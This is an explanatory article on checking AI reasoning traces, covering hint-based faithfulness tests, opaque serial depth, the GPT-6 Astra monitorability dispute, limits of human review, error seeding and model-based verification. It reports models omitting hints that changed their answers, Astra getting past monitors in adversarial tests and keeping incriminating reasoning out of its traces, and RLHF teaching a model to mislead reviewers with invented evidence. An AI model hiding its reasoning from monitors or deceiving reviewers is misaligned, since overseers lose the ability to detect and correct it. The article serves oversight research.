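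Question difficulty may also explain part of the correlation. Models tend to answer easy questions correctly and with little hesitation, so tidy traces are correlated with accuracy across benchmarks, but this does not help anyone choose between two answers to the same hard question. Kim and Yang compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, using another model's preference as the standard, although the preferred answer is not necessarily correct. That model preferred the answer with the higher-scoring trace in 64% of mathematics prompts, 56% of coding prompts and 50% of creative-writing prompts, the last no better than chance.

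Kim and Yang acknowledge that the main limitation is that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score highly. The ticket trace that ends in $72 is an example. It states a rule, applies it to the party of eight and multiplies correctly, but the score does not depend on what the museum charges.

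## Whether the trace reports how the answer was produced

Suppose a company uses a model to screen expense claims, and the model rejects a $140 taxi fare. The trace gives the receipt's missing date as the reason. If the trace is faithful, the same claim will pass with a dated receipt, and the company can predict what the model will do with other undated receipts. If the model rejected the fare because it was over $100, a dated receipt won't change the decision, and neither will rewriting the system's rule on dates.

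The company needs a faithful trace to diagnose errors like this and to predict other decisions, but it can find out whether this rejection was right without one, by checking its own rules. If they allow undated receipts and fares of this size, the rejection is wrong, even if the trace faithfully reports the rule the model applied.

The company could test the trace by resubmitting the claim with a date. Researchers run similar tests, either adding something to the question to see whether the trace mentions it or altering the trace to see whether the answer changes.

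### Adding a hint to the question

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. They put misleading cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that the cues changed models' answers while the traces gave other reasons. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that work and applies a later version of the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The procedure is:

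1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor in the subject believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the new trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the trace mentions the hint. Step 3 is needed because, if a hint had no effect, a trace that doesn't mention it has left nothing out.

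Chen and colleagues (2025), whose design Young followed, had reported that traces acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint across 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained one. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference.

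DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have been updated. The choice of judge certainly matters. Young also graded the traces with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for traces without a match, and got different rates:

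| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

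The keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, sets it aside and then gives a separate argument for C would pass the keyword search but might not satisfy the judge. The choice of method also changes how the twelve models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by keyword search and seventh by the judge. These results are good evidence that traces often omit something that changed the answer, but weak evidence of how often any particular model's traces do so.

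Some answers may also have changed by chance, since any edit to a prompt can change the answer. The sixth hint only reordered the options, and 186 answers moved to the target. If chance produces no more changes than that, it explains few of the 10,276. It could explain a larger share of the 650 changes that followed the hint about an earlier conversation. That hint has the lowest rate in the table when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge.

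Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines the same gap by inserting text into the trace. One inserted passage gives a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer where a reader would expect him, namely that "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". As the title states, such insertions affected the models' outputs, but the models did not disclose them.

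Greater length is not evidence that a trace is faithful, either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and faithfulness across the 12 models.

### Is leaving out a hint a serious failure?

The hint test detects one narrow kind of omission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may change the model's steps, which then lead to a different answer. In that case the trace shows how the model got from the question to its answer, although it omits the hint's influence on the steps.

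The paper's examples make this plausible. One trace treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed, and this misreading leads to the hinted option. Another leaves out options it should have covered, such as glaciers and grasslands. Others contain false steps.

A reader checking whether the answer is right can catch all of these faults without knowing about the hint. The misreading of "electrical path" is wrong whatever caused it. But finding the faulty step doesn't help someone predict the model's behaviour, because the next question may have no hint, or one that points to a different option. The company with the taxi receipt has the same problem. If high fares cause the model to look for faults in the paperwork, the missing date may really be a step towards the rejection, but the company still won't learn from the trace that the amount matters.

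### Deleting and altering steps

The other kind of test changes the trace and keeps the question the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces for each question. They then had the model answer with each trace cut off after each successive sentence, and with no trace at all. If the model gives the same answer with the whole trace and with none, the trace probably did not determine the answer.

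Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the trace. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They replaced the 24% in the trace with 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was closer. The altered step changed the answer, so the model was using its trace.

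The trace's effect varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% with or without it. A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On a logical reasoning test, Lanham and colleagues found the second-strongest dependence on the trace, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

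Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, models depended less on the trace as they got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a more capable model can often work out the answer before it writes anything.

A change in the answer shows that the trace had some influence. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that such a change does not show that the model relied only on the trace, or that the trace contains all the relevant computation. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have settled on the answer in advance or may have read the planted mistake and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues also accept that a trace written after the answer was settled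 may still describe the reasoning accurately. They could not independently observe the model's internal process to check. Their traces averaged four sentences, so the results may not carry over to the much longer traces of current reasoning models.

### When the work has to pass through the trace

If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, the trace must contain at least some of the work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this into a measurable limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

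Most language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. Information moves up from one layer to the next and forward to later tokens, but it can't move back down unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of basic operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between readable tokens.

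Only operations that must happen in sequence count. A computer can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds. But if each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, and there is no shortcut, a thousand steps take a thousand rounds no matter how many operations the computer can do at once.

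For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length would add only 20. Any longer chain of operations must pass through written tokens. The limit applies to elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, so it does not convert directly to a number of steps in an argument.

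The limit also doesn't ensure that a reader can understand what the tokens carry. In the experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, the shuffled traces were unreadable but still carried useful numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ordinary traces to be easier to understand, because models first learn to predict human writing and so use words with roughly their usual meanings. They warn that this could become less true if developers greatly increase the later training that rewards solving problems.

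Some experiments support their view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by METR, that used tasks on which models did well only with a trace. Models struggled to do these tasks while keeping what a monitor was looking for out of their traces. The low rates in hint experiments may therefore understate how much traces reveal on such tasks. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question at once has little need for a trace, and it needs no reasoning at all to follow a hint that names an option.

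The simplest way to find out whether a task meets this condition is to have the model answer without a trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT is short for chain of thought) does this for 37 sets of tasks. Some of the results, as the percentage of right answers given without any written reasoning, were:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 84 | 97 |
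| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles about visual patterns | 1 | 55 |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Sudoku, crosswords and KenKen still meet the condition for most problems, which makes sense because each entry restricts the others and a solver usually has to fill them in one after another. Grade-school word problems no longer meet it. Competition mathematics met it for most problems with GPT-5.5, but for fewer than a quarter with Astra. So whether a task meets the condition also depends on the model, and a trace that had to contain much of the work for one model may be optional for its successor. A model that can answer without a trace may still have used the one it wrote, but the reader can no longer assume that the answer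 depended on it.

The same post tries to estimate Astra's *time horizon*, which is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 without a trace, this was about 3 minutes. For Astra, the post's rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but the tasks were too easy to support a firm figure. To get that range, the post added ten imaginary sets of tasks, with lengths from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without them, the estimate is 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. One commenter rejected the assumption and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The accuracy figures don't depend on any of this and are more informative.

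An older finding also no longer holds. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy, which suggested that models did no useful unwritten work while producing extra text. But adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Extra tokens barely lengthen the longest chain of operations, but they allow more computation in parallel, which the limit on serial depth does not restrict.

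### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over unwritten computation

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model's traces were less informative to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able to control what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to get past its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

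OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from such adversarial tests, and that in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The company saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as one would expect from the argument about serial depth.

Less informative traces also make other measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised that section to emphasise that the count includes only reasoning that appears in the trace. A low count could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or that it writes down less of this reasoning.

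Outside researchers were already arguing about the cause. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer, which runs text through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, explains that the model produces no readable text between these passes, and adds that its only output in natural language is then the final answer. The second claim can't be right about Astra, since OpenAI's own tests examined its written traces. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, makes the general point that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a trace. Reuse adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, so the model may need fewer written steps. He notes that a larger model would have the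 same effect.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula that shows how much looping can matter. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, where a list of *d* numbers represents each token and the text is *S* tokens long, the depth is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂*d* + log₂*S* + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. They count operations somewhat differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the results are not comparable with the Gemma figures above. A model with 60 layers, *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling *d* raises this only to 5,160, but running all 60 layers twice doubles it to 9,840. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights, so even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth.

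OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, he also expects traces to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to the architecture, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. The 2023 results partly support Pachocki, since larger models already relied on their traces less without any looping. But Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were and still fit Pachocki's statement. In November they still described the cause of the drop as unclear. OpenAI has not published enough about the architecture for outsiders to tell how much of the drop comes from looping and how much from training.

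Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote that paper, had been among the first to raise the alarm. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as saying that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning. The accuracy figures for competition mathematics fit that description. Pachocki answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

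The two sides disagree less about what could happen next. Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other companies might take looping much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Some experimental designs go beyond looping and feed a model's internal state back into its first layer in place of a written token. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 such steps, its depth would rise from 4,920 to nearly 5 million, and the argument that long reasoning must appear in the trace would no longer apply.

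For some designs, the depth depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens at once and refines them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

In July 2025 about forty researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers to test how much monitors can learn from traces, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report serial depth as well, because they can calculate it from a model's design before training begins. They present it as a complement to tests on the traces, because a model's serial depth would stay the same even if training turned its traces into gibberish.

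## How much of a long trace people can review

Even a trace that faithfully recorded every step would help only a reader who had time to check it. A trace of 100,000 tokens contains about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for reading English non-fiction, it takes about five and a quarter hours to read. Checking it takes far longer, more than 33 hours if it contains 2,000 steps and each takes a minute to check.

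Current systems can easily produce this much text. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, can work with up to 131,072 tokens at once, which would take nearly seven hours to read. An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running programs or searching the web, can run for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days to answer a research question, and the agents ran hundreds of experiments. Most agents in everyday use work in shorter stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, few enough for a person to read. In the same study, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

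A reader who doesn't have 33 hours might check a random sample of the steps. If one of the 2,000 steps is bad and the reader checks 100, the chance that the sample includes the bad step is 100/2,000, or 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the reader would have to check 1,900 steps. The chance of finding the error is lower than the chance of sampling it if the reader might overlook it.

Sampling works better when errors are common. With 20 bad steps among the 2,000, a sample of 100 includes at least one about 64% of the time. But a clean sample is weak evidence that the whole trace is clean. Even with 58 bad steps, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Sampling can therefore give a rough estimate of a trace's error rate, but it can't establish that an argument is sound when a single bad step would invalidate it.

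### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians faced this problem long before language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Twelve referees reviewed it for the *Annals of Mathematics*. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not certify it and had no energy left to continue.

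The full proof did not appear in print until 2006, and it still contained mistakes. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) includes an addendum of about 13 pages and a list of errata. The referees were right about the theorem, but years of expert reading had not removed every error from the text.

In 2003, Hales announced a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the result, which uses the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. A 2 GHz computer can check the main statement in about five hours, roughly the time a person needs to read 75,000 words. This excludes three subclaims that require much heavier computation. Anyone can rerun the check, so other mathematicians no longer have to rely on the referees' 99% certainty.

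### Code review when the volume triples

Few outputs come with a formal proof, so organisations that use AI heavily still depend on human reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Their number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Review changed as follows:

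| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures don't measure attention directly. But reviewers with twice the load probably spent less time on each change.

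The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is poor evidence that quality held up, because it depends on the same approvals that had become quicker or automatic. Reverts are better evidence, since much more broken code should have forced developers to revert more changes. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

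They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out other harms. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it, so an undiscovered security hole or code that is hard to maintain doesn't affect the revert rate. The share of reverts can also fall while their number grows. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

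Human review has also declined in open-source AI projects on GitHub, where human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the developers in its study rarely monitored agents' logs or reasoning traces, and only skimmed them when they did. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

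### What reviewers miss when they do look

People can miss errors even when they aren't overworked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program contained a planted defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

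Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks for which they gave a rating. If 30% of an agent's programs had defects like these, reviewers with this success rate would leave about 18% of the programs defective. The success rate was 17% among beginners and 57% among advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

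Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that more time alone would have helped. How they used the time also mattered, because many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as trying an ordinary input when the program failed only on an unusual one.

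A long log can distract a reviewer from the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have found the error in seconds by looking at the cart. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster. However, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

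Reviewers can do much better when they know the question from their own work. Kirgis and colleagues had agents, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, write papers on research questions from two unpublished studies. The researchers who had done those studies reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a handful of signals for detecting a change in the data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original study, called this "a huge leap" and criticised the writing for making it hard to tell what was important.

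The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. This kind of review also takes days and needs an expert on the exact question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the NeurIPS conference twice sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

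### Does displayed reasoning help people catch errors?

Developers often show the trace, or a summary of it, so that users can judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but most could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. They saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each group:

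| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% |

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers equally often with or without the trace. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that traces increase acceptance of answers regardless of whether they are right. The trace did help participants recognise right answers, but only 58% of the answers they accepted with it were right, compared with 50% of all the answers.

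Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, of which 44% were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36%, and their judgements were more accurate. Being confused by a trace may therefore be a useful warning, but feeling that one has understood it is poor evidence that the answer is right.

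Results from other experiments are mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, and people also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read raw traces judged 17 of 18 items correctly, but the questions were easy and the answers were easy to verify.

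Readers also notice some faults much more often than others. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69% of the pieces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the pieces with no planted error, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered model reasoning. A confident tone made readers less likely to flag errors.

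Training can make these weaknesses worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model with rewards that imitated human approval, then had it answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Training barely improved its accuracy, but human reviewers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. With a different reward, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

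The reviewers had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words. At 238 words a minute, they could read about 714 words, less than a fifth of the passage, so they had to depend heavily on the model's own argument. The experiment provides little evidence about careful review without time pressure, but reviewers are often rushed.

Later work has tried to weaken the incentive for models to persuade raters. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that raters judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Scoring answers by fixed rules, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, removes the incentive because no person judges them, but it works only for outputs that a program can check.

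### Reviewing a long output in an hour

Suppose a town asks an agent whether to replace its 4,000 street lamps with LEDs. The agent returns a log of 100,000 tokens and concludes that the switch would save $180,000 a year and pay for itself in five years. A reviewer with an hour to spend can proceed as follows:

1. List the claims on which the result depends, before reading the agent's argument. The saving depends on the number of lamps, the power each new lamp saves (90 watts), the hours of use (4,000 a year) and the price of electricity ($0.125 per kilowatt-hour). The payback time also depends on the cost of each new lamp ($225). Both results assume that the town pays for metered electricity. If it pays a fixed charge per lamp, it may save nothing, and a reviewer who starts from the agent's argument could easily overlook an assumption that the agent never mentions.
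2. Recompute the key figures. Each lamp saves 90 × 4,000 = 360,000 watt-hours, or 360 kilowatt-hours, worth $45 a year. For 4,000 lamps that is $180,000. The new lamps cost $900,000, so the payback time is indeed five years.
3. Open the cited sources. The arithmetic is right, but the $0.125 may be the price for households or come from an expired contract. The reviewer has to find the figure in the town's own contract, because a citation in the log doesn't show that the source supports it.
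4. Test extreme cases. If the agent also supplied a spreadsheet, the reviewer can set the hours of use to zero, which should reduce the saving to zero. If the sheet still shows $30,000, it either includes something besides electricity or contains an error.
5. Have a second reader work without seeing the trace. This person gets the question and the town's records, but not the agent's answer, and makes an independent estimate. If it comes to $110,000, the two readers can compare their figures to find out why. Someone who had read the trace would be more likely to repeat its omissions.

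The reviewer has checked six claims instead of 2,000 steps. This is enough if the list is complete, because any mistake elsewhere in the log that affects the result must also affect one of the six. If the list is incomplete, only the second reader is likely to notice. The procedure saves much less work on a long proof, where the result may depend on nearly every step.

An organisation with many outputs must also choose which ones to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much human work a system needs. How well its likely errors stand out from its other outputs probably matters too.

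### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in a document, which software engineers call error seeding. Someone who is not a reviewer inserts the errors, keeps a list of them, and removes them all after the review. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it influenced the final answers of 77 people.

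Suppose the organisation plants 20 errors, and the reviewers catch 14 of them along with 7 real errors. They caught 14/20, or 70%, of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, the number of real errors was

7 ÷ 0.70 = 10

so about 3 remain. This estimate counts only confirmed errors. Reviewers also raise false alarms, as Park and colleagues found, so someone has to verify that the 7 really are mistakes.

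The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is often doubtful. Contradictions and wrong numbers are simple to plant, but a real error may be a missing step. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted contradictions but only 39% of omissions, and the real errors are all omissions. If they find 7 real errors, there are probably about 18 in total, and they have missed 11. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes that the same system has made before, in roughly the same proportions.

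With only 20 planted errors, chance also affects the estimate. Reviewers who catch 14 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the document could have contained between 8 and 15 real errors, of which between 1 and 8 remain. Planting more errors narrows the range, but too many would make the document unnatural and reviewers more alert.

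Reviewers who expect errors may also search harder than usual. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but alertness seems to fade quickly. An organisation will get a more realistic detection rate if it occasionally plants errors in ordinary work without telling reviewers which documents contain them.

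## Using other models to check outputs and steps

When AI systems produce more than people can review, organisations often have another model do the reviewing. A model can check another model's work in four main ways:

| Procedure | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A verdict or grade for the whole output | A grading guide, and preferably a correct solution for comparison |
| Process reward model | A score for each step | Many example steps with labels |
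| Majority vote | The most common of several answers or verdicts | Answers a program can compare, and mistakes that vary between attempts |
| Critic | A list of suspected errors | A person able to confirm each one |

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. It needs a grading guide because graders can reasonably differ over how much a missing justification matters. For example, the scale that *QEDBENCH* (2026) gives its human experts awards 0.25 for a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for one with only a gap in the exposition. Judges also benefit from seeing correct solutions. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that they graded competition proofs substantially better when a multi-step procedure supplied a set of such solutions.

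Judges do best on narrow questions. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) splits the grading guide into separate criteria and has the judge gather evidence for each. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, wrongly marked 21 of 2,586 criteria as met and 44 as unmet. The paper's reported rates imply that the judge passed about 3% of the criteria that the outputs had not met.

In a *majority vote*, a model answers the same question several times, and the user takes the most common answer. This reduces errors from random mistakes. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But voting also reinforces systematic mistakes. If a misleading question gives each attempt a 60% chance of reaching the same wrong answer, the majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

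A person using a *critic* does not have to trust it, because a specific error is much easier to confirm than the absence of errors. A critic that finds nothing therefore provides much weaker evidence than one that points to a specific error. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested a critic on logs of agents that operate phones. The critic was right 90.8% of the time when it named a step as the first error, but it found only 50.8% of the errors.

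### How steps get their labels

A process reward model learns from solutions whose steps have been labelled. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and could mark ambiguous steps neutral. Models trained on step labels were more reliable than those trained only on whether final answers were right, but few organisations can afford so much human labelling.

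Researchers therefore developed a way to label steps automatically, which *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model complete it *N* times.
3. Count the completions, *M*, that end in the known right answer.
4. Use *M*/*N* as the estimated chance of success from that step.

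Some developers label a step with the fraction of completions from it that reach the correct answer. Others label the step correct if even one completion does. *SCAN* (2025) points out that both labels measure whether the completing model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct.

A trace might simplify 16/64 by striking out the sixes. Almost every completion after that step will end in the correct answer, 1/4, so the invalid step gets a label close to 1. A process reward model trained on many such labels learns to reward steps that lead to right answers, whether or not the steps are valid.

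The model completing a solution may correct an error in an earlier step. If it does so in 10% of completions, the one-success rule, which labels a step correct if any completion succeeds, will accept the wrong step 57% of the time with 8 completions and 81% of the time with 16. Running more completions therefore makes the label less reliable in this case. On hard problems, the rule can also label a valid step wrong. If the model succeeds in only 5% of completions after that step, all 8 will fail 66% of the time.

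Some label errors do little damage. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a process reward model using only a label for each whole solution. When 20% of the correct solutions were replaced with flawed ones still labelled correct, the model's score on a standard test fell from 64.3 to 62.0. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on machine-made labels did very poorly at locating errors, and that a model with large-scale step supervision did best.

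Proof assistants can also label steps as correct or incorrect, but translating the steps into formal language causes mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) gives an example in which a mathematically sound step was labeled "incorrect" because its Lean version used a form of a theorem's name that the installed library did not accept.

### Finding the first wrong step

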